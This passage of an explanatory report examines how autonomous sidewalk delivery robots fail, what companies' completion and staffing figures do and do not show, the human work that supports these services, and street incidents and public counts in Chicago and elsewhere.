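These figures probably make sidewalks look harder than they are for commercial robots. The simulated pedestrians follow fixed rules, while real people usually step aside. Each policy also had only one camera, whereas commercial robots carry more sensors and often maps. FlowPilot's results depended heavily on the test. Even after tuning, it failed nearly half its simulated 20 m attempts, but on real routes it needed a person for only 1.2% of the distance.

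The weakest scores may also improve quickly. Liu and colleagues trained FlowPilot further on simulated crosswalks and gestures. In small real-world tests, its success rate rose from zero to 40% on crosswalks with pedestrians and from zero to 50% on gestures. Those rates would still be dangerous on a street, but the added training examples required no outdoor driving.

### How a robot can tell that it is out of its depth

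A robot without human backup could tolerate some weaknesses if it recognised them in time to stop or take another route. One way is to use the policy's own probabilities. A common measure of how undecided it is, called entropy, is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ).

The entropy H is 0 if FlowPilot assigns all its probability to one of its 64 paths, and ln 64, about 4.2, if it spreads the probability evenly over all of them. In the second case, the robot might slow down or call for help. An even split between passing a lamp post on the left and on the right gives an H of only about 0.7, which is harmless as long as the robot picks one. Engineers can also train several copies of a policy from different random starting points. The copies tend to agree in familiar scenes, so disagreement suggests that the scene is new.

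Progress checks measure only whether the robot is advancing on its trip. A rule such as "call for help after moving less than 2 m in a minute" would catch both of FlowPilot's deadlocks. It would also trigger at a slow traffic light, unless the robot detects that it is waiting for one.

*Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026), by the head of autonomous delivery at the robot company Avride, describes a system in which a second model looks at the whole scene. Every few seconds, each robot blurs faces and number plates and sends a snapshot to a large vision-language model in the cloud. A written prompt lists the unusual or sensitive situations to look for, such as a crime scene, or roadwork where wet cement resembles an ordinary grey sidewalk. If the model tags the scene as critical, it alerts a remote assistant, who looks at the live video. The model never steers, because a slow or broken connection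 would then make the robot unsafe. Avride first used the system to pick out rare scenes for training data.

This addresses a real weakness, since a robot can correctly identify a police officer and still not recognize that it is about to roll through an investigation. But Nefedov doesn't report how many such scenes the model misses or how often it raises a false alarm. At one snapshot every five seconds, 300 robots would send 216,000 an hour, so even one false alarm per 10,000 snapshots would mean about 22 needless alerts an hour. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more of the scenes it should flag.

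The timing also leaves gaps, because a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 7.5 m in the five seconds between snapshots, which is enough to reach the cement before the next one. As Avride describes it, the system still relies on a person at the final step, so it gives the human backup better information but doesn't replace it.

### Why silent failures escape these checks

A policy can assign a high probability to the wrong action. Clean glass looks like open air, which is common in the training data, so a policy can steer towards the glass of a bus shelter with entropy near zero. Several copies trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistake. Progress checks don't help either, because the robot keeps moving towards its goal until it hits the glass.

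Extra sensors protect a robot only if they fail for different reasons. If three sensors each miss an obstacle once in 100 times, independently of one another, all three will miss it once in a million times. If they all depend on light and the obstacle is transparent, all three may miss it closer to once in 100 times. In an article that GRASP Lab republished, Ali Kashani, the head of Serve Robotics, said that three sensors had failed at the same moment in his company's Chicago crash. He called this unusual, as it would be if the failures were independent. An ultrasonic sensor is a better addition than a fourth camera because it can detect glass, which stops sound.

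The cloud model has more general knowledge than the policy, so it may detect errors that don't show up in the policy's own probabilities. But it uses the same cameras, and it checks for situations that someone thought to describe in the prompt.

In the outdoor trials of MIMIC and FlowPilot, an operator took over when they saw trouble, such as the robot drifting towards the grass, whether or not the robot had detected a problem. The takeover counts therefore include failures that the robot would not have reported in regular service, which is a strength of these trials. To judge whether the robots could work alone, we would also need to know how many of the counted failures the robot flagged before the operator reacted.

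### What a few kilometres cannot show about a year of service

FlowPilot's two outdoor tests covered about 20 km in total. If a robot had a serious accident once every 1,000 km, 20 km of testing would have a 2% chance of including one. At that rate, a fleet of 100 robots, each driving 20 km a day, would have about two such accidents a day.

A longer test in the same week would still miss seasonal changes. Over a year, leaves and snow cover the kerb, builders close sidewalks, and a low sun shines straight down some streets for a few days each spring and autumn. The robot also changes as its lens gets scratched and its wheels wear. FlowPilot's simulated tests suggest that such changes could matter. The untuned policy's success fell from 42% to between 24% and 29% with different driving behaviour and an altered camera, including a 20% change in focal length. Researchers also choose when to go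 out, whereas orders for hot food may well peak on cold, wet evenings.

Having a safety operator also makes it harder to tell how the robot would perform alone. When the operator takes over, nobody learns whether the robot would have braked by itself or hit the pedestrian. A nervous operator makes the robot look worse than it is, and a quick one prevents crashes that would have shown how serious a fault was. The takeover rate estimates how often an operator chooses to step in. The same robot's accident rate without an operator could be well below that, and its rate of failed deliveries could be higher or lower than the takeover rate, depending on how many deadlocks it can get out of without help.

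## What delivery fleets report, and the work they leave to people

Delivery fleets have covered far more sidewalk than the outdoor trials, and in every season, but the companies' headline figures are not the takeover counts that researchers use.

Starship, Serve and Coco each report a fleet of at least a thousand robots. All the figures in the table are self-reported. Starship's come from a June press release (Starship Technologies, 2026). Serve's come from its first-quarter results (Serve Robotics, 2026) and NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Coco's come from a July press release (Coco Robotics, 2026) and *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations* (Musa, 2026), which is marked as partner content.

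| Company | Robots | Deliveries so far | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship | More than 3,000 (June 2026) | More than 10 million (June 2026) | More than 300 locations |
| Serve | About 2,000 (third quarter of 2026) | Nearly 2 million (May 2026) | 40 cities and 27 hospitals |
| Coco | More than 1,000 built (November 2026) | More than 500,000 (July 2026) | Cities in the US, Finland and the UK |

Fleet counts can include idle robots. Serve had about 2,000 robots deployed in the first quarter of 2026, but an average of 812 were active each day, up from 73 a year earlier. The idle robots may have lacked orders rather than ability. In May the company expected revenue of about $26 million for the year, but by its third-quarter call it had lowered that forecast to $12 million.

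Serve's total of "nearly 2 million" deliveries also includes indoor ones, because the company bought Diligent Robotics, which makes hospital robots. Hospital corridors have no kerbs or turning cars, so the total is a poor measure of the robots' experience on sidewalks. Starship's record is similarly mixed, because part of it comes from US university campuses, which the company is leaving to concentrate on grocery and hot food delivery.

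Forecasts deserve less weight than counts. Buntz put Coco's fleet at more than 1,000 robots in April 2025. Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, told Asplund in *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics* that he expected around 10,000 by the following year. In November 2026 the reported number was again "more than 1,000". The real number may be well above that, but the reported figure gives no sign of a tenfold increase. Starship plans to have 12,000 robots by 2027, up from about 2,700 in January 2026, according to wallstreet-online's *Lieferroboter trotzen Schnee, Eis und dem Fachkräftemangel*.

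DoorDash's robot, Dot, is at an earlier stage. *Во Фримонте стартует доставка еды роботами от DoorDash* (2026) describes a pilot in Fremont, California, that began in March with up to three robots supervised by operators. If the results and residents' reactions are good, the number could grow to 30, possibly working fully autonomously. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Robot in your bike lane?* (2026) reports that DoorDash is testing Dot in rain, sleet and snow in Salt Lake City but not yet taking orders. The company told a city board there that Dot had saved 11,252 gallons of petrol in Arizona by replacing courier driving. At an assumed 25 miles to the gallon, that is about 280,000 miles.

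Dot is also much heavier and faster than the small robots in the table. It weighs 350 pounds (159 kg) and can travel at 20 mph (32 km/h), mostly in bike lanes. Starship's robots weigh about 35 kg and travel at no more than 6 km/h. At top speed, Dot has roughly 130 times the kinetic energy of a Starship robot, so the same steering fault could do far more harm.

### Two fleets with the same completion rate

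PYMNTS gives Serve's completion rate as 99.8%. Ali Kashani, who heads Serve, told investors that it was 99.9% in both the second and third quarters of 2026. His figure is the share of orders picked up by Serve's robots that reach the customer, so it leaves out any order that a robot was supposed to collect but never did.

The rate also includes trips on which people helped. Let a be the share of trips the robots finish alone and r the share of the remaining trips that people rescue. The completion rate is then

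C = a + (1 − a)r.

Very different robots can produce the same C. The two fleets below are invented, and each makes 1,000 deliveries.

| | Fleet that finishes 90% alone | Fleet that finishes 98% alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered without help | 900 | 980 |
| Share of the rest that people rescue | 98% | 90% |
| Delivered after a rescue | 98 | 18 |
| Never delivered | 2 | 2 |
| Completion rate | 99.8% | 99.8% |
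| Never delivered if nobody helped | 100 | 20 |

Customers would find the two services equally reliable, but without human operators, failures would rise by as much as fiftyfold in one fleet and tenfold in the other. The last row is a worst case, because operators sometimes step in when the robot would have managed by itself.

A completion rate can also rise without better robots or software. The fleet that finishes 90% alone could go from 99.8% to 99.9% by rescuing 99% of its stuck robots instead of 98%. A fleet with a person steering every robot from start to finish could also reach 99.9%. Serve's figure shows only that its robots finish no more than 99.9% of collected orders alone.

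Starship's best-known claim does concern human help. Realtid's *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*, which draws on The Economist, reports the company as saying that the number of times staff have to help per kilometre has fallen by about 87%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. If occasions for help arise at random and a trip is 2 km long, an old rate of one per kilometre would mean a new rate of 0.13, with about 77% of trips needing no help. With an old rate of one per 10 km, about 97% of trips would now need none. An 87% fall is therefore consistent with very different amounts of human backup.

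### What staffing figures add

In 2025 Serve had one supervisor in a control room for every four robots on the street, according to SupplyChainBrain's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. If a supervisor can steer only one robot at a time, remote steering took up at most a quarter of the robots' working time on average. The true share could be far lower, since a supervisor may spend most of a shift watching rather than steering.

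In 2025 Serve's robots drove themselves most of the time, but Serve was still paying for a lot of supervision. Kashani wants one person to handle hundreds of robots or more. On the third-quarter call, he said improvements in autonomy were reducing the cost of support staff, which implies that Serve was making progress but still had support staff.

In April 2025 Buntz described Coco's robots as remotely piloted. In February 2026 the company launched a new model, Coco 2, which Coco Robotics (2026) presented as "the shift from human-guided robotics to full autonomy". Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*, reported that it works without relying on remote drivers and can use bike lanes and roads at up to 13 mph where the law allows. Before Coco opens in a new city, its robots drive around for about a week to map sidewalks, ramps and obstacles. Human workers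 also help to track congestion.

Five months after that launch, Coco said in its July release that every ten robots create about one full-time operations job, with duties that include monitoring and field support. "Full autonomy" therefore seems to mean that nobody drives the robot by default, though people still stand by. Rash had already told Asplund that Coco would always keep some remote operators so that someone could act when the fleet runs into trouble.

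If ten robots each work 12 hours a day, seven days a week, they work 840 hours a week in total. One 40-hour job per ten robots is then just under three minutes of human work per robot-hour. Serve's ratio of one supervisor to four robots is 15 minutes per robot-hour, before counting any maintenance.

The two figures probably don't cover the same people, though. Coco gave its ratio while describing its investment in the local workforce, but Rash says the company's software moves remote operators between orders and between countries, so a count of Washington jobs may leave out operators abroad. Such a count can also miss contractors. Musa reports that a company called Tyred handles Coco's battery swaps, maintenance, cleaning, overnight storage and emergency call-outs in the UK, and those call-outs are field rescue even when a contractor does them.

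### The figures that would settle it

Five figures would show how much a fleet relies on people. The companies' headline numbers come close to some of them.

| Figure needed | Nearest company figure |
|---|---|
| Share of deliveries finished with no help of any kind | Serve's 99.9% completion rate, which includes helped trips |
| Interventions per delivery, remote and in the field, with a definition | Starship's 87% fall per kilometre, reported without a level |
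| Minutes of human work per delivery, contractors included | Serve's one supervisor per four robots (2025); Coco's one job per ten robots (2026) |
| Share of suitable orders that a robot accepts and collects | Serve's completion rate, which starts only at pickup |
| Share of orders that arrive on time and intact | Coco's stated aim of approaching 99.9% |

The companies should have most of this information already. A remote operator's software can log when a session starts and ends, and a contractor normally bills for call-outs. Cities could require companies to publish the information as a condition of approval. Fremont, for instance, has to review and approve any expansion of the Dot pilot separately, so before it agrees to 30 robots, it could ask what share of deliveries needed no help.

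Even complete logs would miss help from passers-by, and they would miss silent failures unless a customer complained or somebody later checked the video.

### Do couriers do worse?

A completion rate of 99.9% sounds better than most people's experience of food delivery. Rash, a Coco executive, told Asplund that he imagines human drivers are 95% to 98% reliable, and probably do much worse in places with severe weather.

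He then added, "Don't quote me on that number because I don't know the exact number." He based it on his own experience and what Coco sees in its work. The number is an informed guess by someone who sells the alternative, and it is weak evidence until independent data support it.

The guess may also refer to a different measure from Serve's rate. In the same interview, Daniel Singer, Coco's chief business officer, counted cold food, missing items and late arrivals as failures, as well as orders that never come. Hot food has a delivery window of only 15 or 20 minutes, so a courier can easily miss it. Serve's rate is the share of collected orders that reach the customer, so it could count a courier's delivery as a success even if the complete order arrived half an hour late, which would be a failure by Singer's standard.

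Singer used a made-up example to explain why the last few percentage points of reliability matter so much. A company earns $1 on each of 100 orders, with an average order worth $50. If it refunds two of them, which is 98% reliability, it makes nothing. It makes $50 at 99% and $90 at 99.8%, and loses $150 at 95%. Real margins and refunds differ, as Singer said, but the example shows why a robot company would care about the difference between 98% and 99%, which a customer ordering once a week might hardly notice.

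The choice of orders can distort the comparison even when both sides use the same definition. DoorDash told officials in Salt Lake City that Dot could take orders that couriers normally decline, and that couriers would keep larger orders and those that need human judgement. In *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics*, Browning (2026) reports a similar division in the UK, where robots are to handle short, low-margin city trips while riders concentrate on longer ones.

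Suppose couriers fail on 1% of easy orders and 8% of hard ones, and that half of all orders are hard. Their overall reliability is 95.5%, which falls within Rash's range. A robot that took only easy orders and failed on 1% of them would be 99% reliable. It would look much more reliable than the couriers, even though they do equally well on easy orders. A fair test would assign similar orders to robots and couriers at random, start counting at the same moment, and count late food the same way for both.

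Coco can reasonably argue that a robot company has an advantage over a delivery platform because it can find the cause of a recurring failure and fix it in every vehicle at once. A platform relies on independent drivers and restaurants to sort out problems between themselves. Rash thinks this gives robots more room to improve. He also acknowledges that the company becomes responsible for every decision on the trip, without two people on the spot to work out what to do.

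### Who loads the robot

The service that Epoch AI's reviewers graded as a pilot deployment does less than a courier, because people do the parts that need hands. A Coco robot waits outside until restaurant staff come out and put the food in. Rash says Coco added thousands of restaurants this way without training anyone. But someone on staff has to leave the counter to load the robot, which they wouldn't have to do for a courier.

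When restaurant staff are busy, DoorDash has tried paying a courier to load the robot. *DoorDash Sends Drivers to Restaurants Just to Load Food Into Delivery Robots* (Gil, 2026) retells a Business Insider report about Devena Bybee, a DoorDash courier in Mesa, Arizona. In July she accepted an offer in the app, drove about two miles to a restaurant, picked up an order and put it into a Dot robot in the parking lot. She had to photograph each step. The job took about five minutes and paid roughly $5.

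DoorDash calls this a limited pilot to support restaurants at their busiest times, in a statement quoted by El Diario NY (*DoorDash paga a repartidores por ayudar a sus robots de entrega*, 2026). Bybee told Business Insider that she couldn't see how it was efficient, since a restaurant employee could have loaded the robot. Robert Bruno, a professor of labour relations at the University of Illinois, says a restaurant with many robot orders has an incentive to pass the loading to gig workers, who don't get the hourly pay and benefits of most restaurant staff (Labor Education Program, *Professor Bruno quoted in Business Insider*).

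DoorDash says Dot is best suited to trips under four miles, so on some orders a person who drives two miles to load the robot, as Bybee did, could travel as far as the robot does. Realtid reports that Starship says it is close to delivering an order for less than £1. A $5 loading fee would be several times that amount, so paying someone to load the robot makes sense as an occasional fallback but would undo the savings if every order needed it.

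Researchers wouldn't count this loading as an intervention, because the service plans for a person to load every order. A company could reduce its interventions to zero and still need someone to load the robot at the start of each trip. Loading could continue without human backup on standby, as long as restaurants kept agreeing to do it.

### Who comes to the kerb

At drop-off, customers collect the order from the robot themselves, as in Uber's robot service. DoorDash says Dot's compartment unlocks through the app when the robot arrives, and Coco's works the same way. The robot only has to reach a suitable spot outside and send a notification.

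Delivery robots lose time waiting for customers to collect their orders. Rash says this takes about three minutes on average once the robot arrives, and that the slowest tenth of customers may take 10 or 15 minutes or longer. Buntz gives a median trip of about one mile for Coco's older robots, which took about 12 minutes at 5 mph. A slow customer can therefore keep the robot waiting for as long as it spent driving. Coco 2 can have up to six compartments that open for different customers, which saves trips but lets one slow customer delay other people's orders.

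Customers who can't easily come down, because of illness, a disability or a sleeping child, get much less from this service than from a courier who climbs to the third floor. If the app offers a courier, they may choose one, and the robot's completion rate then excludes the deliveries that most need someone to bring the food up.

Weather also limits what the robots can do. DoorDash says that Dot operates in "everyday" conditions in its existing cities and that the Salt Lake City pilot is meant to build the safety case for rain and snow. Other companies claim to handle harsher weather. Starship has started a service in Lapland, and Coco says its robots have worked through floods in Miami and heavy snow in Chicago. But uncleared snow can block even a weatherproof robot. Walking around New York after a blizzard, Jones noted that neighbours hadn't shovelled some of the paths and that Coco's robot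 would need legs to get over the mounds.

### Legs for the stairs

Some companies are building robots with legs for the last stretch of a delivery. In March 2026 Amazon bought Rivr, a Zurich company whose four-legged robots have wheels at the ends of their legs, so they can roll on flat ground and step up stairs. PYMNTS, citing CNBC and TechCrunch, reports that Rivr had raised $25 million and was last valued at about $100 million. Amazon had shut down the program for its own wheeled sidewalk robot, Scout, in 2022.

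Amazon's purchase of Rivr is evidence that it takes the problem of stairs seriously. Rivr's robots can climb stairs, but the purchase doesn't yet show that they can do so reliably while carrying parcels into unfamiliar buildings. PYMNTS describes only planned tests, in which the robot is to help a delivery worker carry packages to the doorstep. Because the worker stays on the route, a person would be a few metres away if the robot got stuck on a step.

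Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, is trying a similar division of labour. Spot rides in a van, and a driver loads boxes onto a conveyor on its back. The robot then crosses kerbs, stairs, gravel or ice and sets each package down. In one demonstration it delivered a carton of eggs. In the pilot, the company wants Spot to deliver 200 packages a day, five days a week, alongside a driver.

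Spot costs roughly $75,000. At 200 packages a day for 260 working days, it would carry 52,000 a year, which puts the purchase price at about $1.44 per package if the robot lasted one year and 48 cents if it lasted three. Repairs and the driver's wages would be extra. The robot can save money only if the driver does other work in the meantime, such as sorting the next boxes or serving the house across the road. The driver still has to pick out the right box and load it, which is the harder problem for a service without people.

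A front step is also a much shorter climb than three floors of a block of flats. In the noodle delivery, the courier has to get through a street door before reaching the stairs, and a robot would need more than legs to turn the handle.

### Drones

A drone avoids the sidewalk's pedestrians, kerbs and road crossings. DoorDash's new six-propeller drone picks up, carries and delivers packages with a winch, according to Cadena 3's *DoorDash presenta su estrategia de drones con un innovador avión*. A photograph in Muller (2026), *DoorDash expands menu of delivery options with custom-built drone*, shows it hovering near a house while it lowers a package on a tether. It doesn't need a door or a place to land, but it does need clear space below. DoorDash's software uses the weather, the flight range and ground traffic to decide which orders can go by air. Browning (2026), in *DoorDash builds drone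 delivery around the restaurant*, reports that the company designed the system around restaurants' work before it designed the aircraft, and that it plans its first pilot deliveries in Northern California. Rash objects that a dense city often has nowhere safe to lower a meal, and that waiting three minutes for a customer drains a drone's battery. He runs a competing business, but his objection applies to the noodle order, because the customer lives on the third floor and has no yard. The drone is better suited to houses with gardens, where couriers already had a fairly easy job.

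### Vehicles on the road

A driverless car or van avoids different steps of the delivery. It uses lanes, signals and road markings made for vehicles, and it never has to squeeze past a queue or find a dropped kerb, but it can't get as close to the door. Rash argues that restaurants in places such as Manhattan or downtown Chicago won't use a vehicle that has to find somewhere to stop, because someone would have to carry the food to it. The customer would also have to walk to the vehicle. A van that ran only between a parcel depot and a neighbourhood pickup point would avoid even more steps, because staff could load it in a prepared yard and customers would collect their parcels from the pickup point. It would have to drive well, but it would need almost none of the skills a courier uses on foot.

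DoorDash has also used driverless cars to deliver food. Fortune (2026) describes a partnership, announced in October 2025, in which Waymo cars deliver DoorDash orders to customers in the Phoenix area. According to reports in February 2026, DoorDash was paying couriers to close the doors of Waymo cars. El Diario NY, citing Business Insider, places the payments in Atlanta and says both companies promised cars that would close their own doors in the future.

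The details of the case come from news reports that retell one another, so they don't establish how often cars got stuck or what each rescue cost. But they do show that a car able to drive itself through city traffic had no way to push a door shut. A passer-by could have done it in a second but had no reason to, so the company had to find someone, tell them where the car was and pay them to go.

A motor in the car door is a sensible fix, and much easier than giving the car an arm. Waymo can add one because it controls how its cars are built. A delivery company can likewise give its robot a lid that unlocks by phone, but it can't fit a motor to the restaurant's front door or the entrance of the customer's building. Each landlord would have to do that, and until they do, somebody has to hold the door or come outside.

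## Incident reports and observation on the street

Restaurant staff, couriers and customers help with a robot's delivery because someone has asked them to. People with no part in the order also end up stepping around the robot, pulling it out of snow or, in one case, calling its owner from a police cordon. Fleet figures don't include these people. A delivery also counts as successful in the completion rate if the robot hurts someone on the way and then hands over the food.

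The table lists five incidents from the year to September 2026, each with a different cause.

| Date | Robot and place | What went wrong first |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Serve, West Hollywood | The robot misjudged where a man on a mobility scooter was going |
| 22 March 2026 | Serve, Chicago | The robot's sensors missed a glass panel |
| 24 March 2026 | Coco, Chicago | A remote operator steered the robot through a bus shelter |
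| 15 June 2026 | DoorDash's Dot, Chandler, Arizona | The robot drove towards a police operation and did not respond to officers |
| 31 August 2026 | Several Coco robots, Chicago | An error rerouted them all at once |

### Two bus shelters in three days

Popular Science reports that videos of the first Chicago crash show the Serve robot almost halfway past a bus shelter when it swerved and went through the glass. It stood still for a few moments, backed up several feet and later drove off, shedding glass from its lid. The crash injured nobody. Serve said three sensors failed at once, which makes this a failure of perception. The failure was also silent, because a robot that had detected it would have stopped. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*, Serve said its local team cleaned up as soon as the company learned of the crash,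 but didn't say whether the robot or somebody on the street had reported it.

Two days later a Coco robot broke another shelter while a person was helping it. Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations, said in the article that GRASP Lab republished that dim light had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had decided to go through the shelter to get around one of its posts. Coco told Popular Science that the cause had nothing to do with location, though some people on social media blamed a new positioning system partly trained on images from *Pokémon Go* players.

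A remote operator sees the street through the robot's cameras, so the same dim light may have hidden the glass from both of them. Operators, like extra sensors, add little protection when they fail for the same reason as the robot. Coco has since told its operators never to drive through a bus shelter, however clear it looks. Without an operator, this robot would not have received the instruction to drive through the shelter, but it might have stayed stuck at the post.

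It was cloudy and about 35°F (2°C) at the time of each crash. If the same conditions make glass hard for two companies' robots to detect, failures will cluster, and a yearly average will hide some weeks with many failures.

Both companies called their crashes rare. Hansen said in Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* that this was Coco's first collision with such a structure in more than a million miles. Serve said it had completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without "a single serious incident", though that depends on what counts as serious. Government Technology also reports that a Chicago man said he tripped over a Serve robot in autumn 2025 and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. A Serve representative said the man had walked away with no visible marks, but the company later processed a claim for him.

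### When stopping is the wrong response

In West Hollywood, a safety stop led to a collision. Mark Chaney, a disability advocate who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter when a Serve robot repeatedly swerved into his path. He accelerated to get around it, the robot braked, and he ran into it.

Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that Serve examined the incident and found that the system that predicts pedestrians' movements so the robot can yield to them had put the robot in Chaney's way. Serve also found that the robot then sensed a person close by and came to a full stop, which the company calls its fail-safe state.

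A robot that stops when something gets close leaves little room. At 2 m/s, a scooter travels 2 m in the second or so that its driver needs to react, before it starts to slow down. Serve could make the robot react earlier or pull to one side before stopping. The company said it would make improvements but did not describe them.

Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, along with death threats and accusations that he had staged the collision for money. Serve's own findings support his main complaint that the robot kept getting in his way.

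Dot's encounter with the police raises a different problem with stopping. Officers in Chandler were dealing with a possible weapons incident when Dot approached on a scheduled delivery. During the operation, they set off a flash-bang, a type of stun grenade, at a house. According to *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*, officers directed Dot to turn around, but it kept moving towards their perimeter. Geo News (2026) reports that they had to contact DoorDash and that a technician took the robot away in a box truck.

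DoorDash said that Dot had "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely. This can be true of the end of the encounter even if Dot drove on at the beginning. Stopping was better than continuing through the scene, and nobody reported an injury involving the robot. But the officers needed the 159 kg robot to leave, and if it behaved as designed, the design gave them no quick way to move it.

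The first failure was therefore a failure to understand, which is consistent with how poorly learned policies scored when simulated pedestrians gestured to them to stop. DoorDash says that Dot has safely navigated road closures and emergency vehicles in testing, but a robot can pass a parked ambulance without having to follow an officer's orders.

The incident also shows how much a service depends on human backup. Dot has remote operators, but a technician still had to remove it in person. Moritz, a legal writer, suggests in *DoorDash Food Delivery Robot Refuses to Leave SWAT Scene* that the officers had the legal authority to disable the robot but may not have known how to do so safely. A company with no human backup would at least need to give emergency services a way to move or switch off its robots.

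Within days of Chaney's collision, someone in Los Angeles filmed a Serve robot blocking a fire truck that was responding to a call. Futurism reports that in April 2026 a delivery robot stayed at a police scene in Hollywood for about three minutes, until responders wheeled a man away on a stretcher. A bystander complained that police would have arrested him for going as close as the robot did.

### An error shared by many robots

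In the August incident in Chicago, a woman out for a run filmed a cluster of Coco robots clogging the sidewalk, but there was no collision. Coco said a deployment error had caused several robots to reroute at the same time as they left their station for the day, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

Each robot may have been driving correctly. The fault was in how the fleet worked as a whole, so testing a single robot would probably have missed it. Shared faults can also leave many vehicles needing help at the same time, as happened to driverless cars during a power cut in San Francisco.

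### Which incidents become public

The broken shelters and Chaney's collision became well known because cameras recorded them, but some less famous incidents did more harm. In October 2025, an Uber Eats robot and a cyclist collided in a Jersey City bike lane, leaving the cyclist with a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a woman said a delivery robot ran over her foot while she waited at an intersection.

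At Arizona State University, a Starship robot abruptly changed direction and ran into an employee, who fell and was hurt. It then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. 404 Media learned of this from a police report. Starship offered the woman its insurance details and promo codes for its delivery service.

Other videos come from people who look for robots in trouble. 404 Media reports in a separate article that activists in Los Angeles have been filming robots in awkward positions. Their footage is real, but it can't show how often robots get into those positions, because people don't post videos of uneventful trips.

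Incident databases don't remove this bias, because they rely heavily on news coverage. The AI Incident Database used a local news report for its entry on the Coco crash and lists the Serve crash as a separate incident. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026) covers both crashes in one entry. A researcher counting entries would find two incidents in the first database and one in the second.

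### Chicago's trial and its two counts

Chicago's City Council approved a pilot program for sidewalk robots in 2022. According to City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*, companies need a special business permit and may deliver orders only within a small radius of the restaurant or shop. The city's business and transport departments run the program. WBEZ Chicago's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026) reports that Coco started in late 2024 and Serve in September 2025, and that each had 50 robots in the city by February 2026. The program will end in May 2027 unless the Council acts.

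The permit requires companies to report injuries, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026) says that both departments also review monthly reports from the companies, and that a person always monitors Coco's robots in Chicago. The article appeared a month after Coco advertised "full autonomy" for its newest model.

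For 2025, Coco and Serve reported "a handful" of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles in Chicago. This is one of the few incident counts for delivery robots that includes the distance traveled. If a handful means five, the rate was about one per 6,000 miles. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one per 2,600 miles to one per 18,500.

Residents produced a very different count. Josh Robertson, who started a petition against the program, added an optional incident form to it and had received about 850 reports by February 2026. That is roughly one report for every 35 miles driven in 2025.

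Both counts could be accurate, because they cover different things. The most common complaint on the form was obstruction, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. If a robot blocks a crosswalk for three minutes, the company may have no safety incident to report, even if five people fill in the form. Nobody has verified the residents' reports, and people who dislike the robots are more likely to submit one. The companies' count depends on what they recognise as an incident, so it can miss a near-collision or an injured person who leaves without reporting it.

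### The petition and the ward survey

Robertson wants the city to pause the program until it has published safety and accessibility findings, held a public hearing and set clear rules. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reported that his petition had more than 2,350 signatures in December 2025, and it had about 3,700 in March 2026. Chicago has about 2.7 million residents, so the petition shows that some people object strongly but not what share of the city agrees with them.

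Both companies wanted to expand in the 1st Ward. Alderman Daniel La Spata held a public meeting with them, and his office then circulated an online survey. It drew roughly 500 responses, according to Futurism's *You've Been Served*. Of those who answered, 83.7% strongly disagreed with expansion.

Residents chose whether to answer the survey, and people upset enough to attend the meeting or follow the issue were probably more likely to do so. The margin of error for a random sample of 500 people, about three percentage points, therefore doesn't apply. An average Chicago ward has about 54,000 residents, so perhaps 1% took part. Around 420 people were strongly opposed, which an elected official might reasonably take seriously, but the survey can't show what most of the ward thinks.

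The survey also asked only about expansion. La Spata refused to let either company expand but allowed Coco to stay in its existing area, so Popular Science overstated his decision by calling it a temporary ban.

Opinions elsewhere are mixed. Bayard Elfvin, whose security camera recorded the Serve crash, said the robots don't bother him. Glendale, near Los Angeles, had paused robot deliveries, but its council has since approved a one-year pilot for two companies with 30 robots each. Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that Elen Asatryan, a council member who supported the pilot, said she loved the robots but wanted companies to respond faster when one breaks down.

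### The people who make room

A robot can travel along a crowded sidewalk partly because people get out of its way. Robertson told CBS News that when a robot with bright headlights came towards his family, they instinctively moved aside. The robot's log may record the sidewalk as clear during that encounter.

*Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) uses video recordings of delivery robots to examine how people on the street make room for them. *With a Little Help of Humans* (Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss, 2022) examines robots stuck in snow and the passers-by who helped free them. Systematic studies like these can capture brief adjustments that nobody would report as an incident. But they cover only a few places, so they can establish that people help robots, but not how often they do so across a whole fleet.

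*Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (2024) uses videos that members of the public posted online. Such videos can cover more places than a research team could visit, but they again over-represent moments that somebody found worth filming.

Company figures don't include help from passers-by, because they can help without calling the company. If a robot's wheels spin in the snow for 40 seconds before a stranger pushes it free, the company's software may record only a short delay and then a successful delivery. A motion sensor could detect somebody lifting the robot, but a gentle push is harder to identify, and almost nothing in the data would show that a person stepped into the road to let it pass.

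Uncounted help from passers-by could matter a great deal to a service without human backup. Suppose a company's robots complete 980 of 1,000 deliveries without help from its staff, but passers-by free the robot on 30 of those. The company might expect 20 failures per 1,000 deliveries if it removed its staff. If it expanded to quieter streets, where nobody was around to help, it could have 50.

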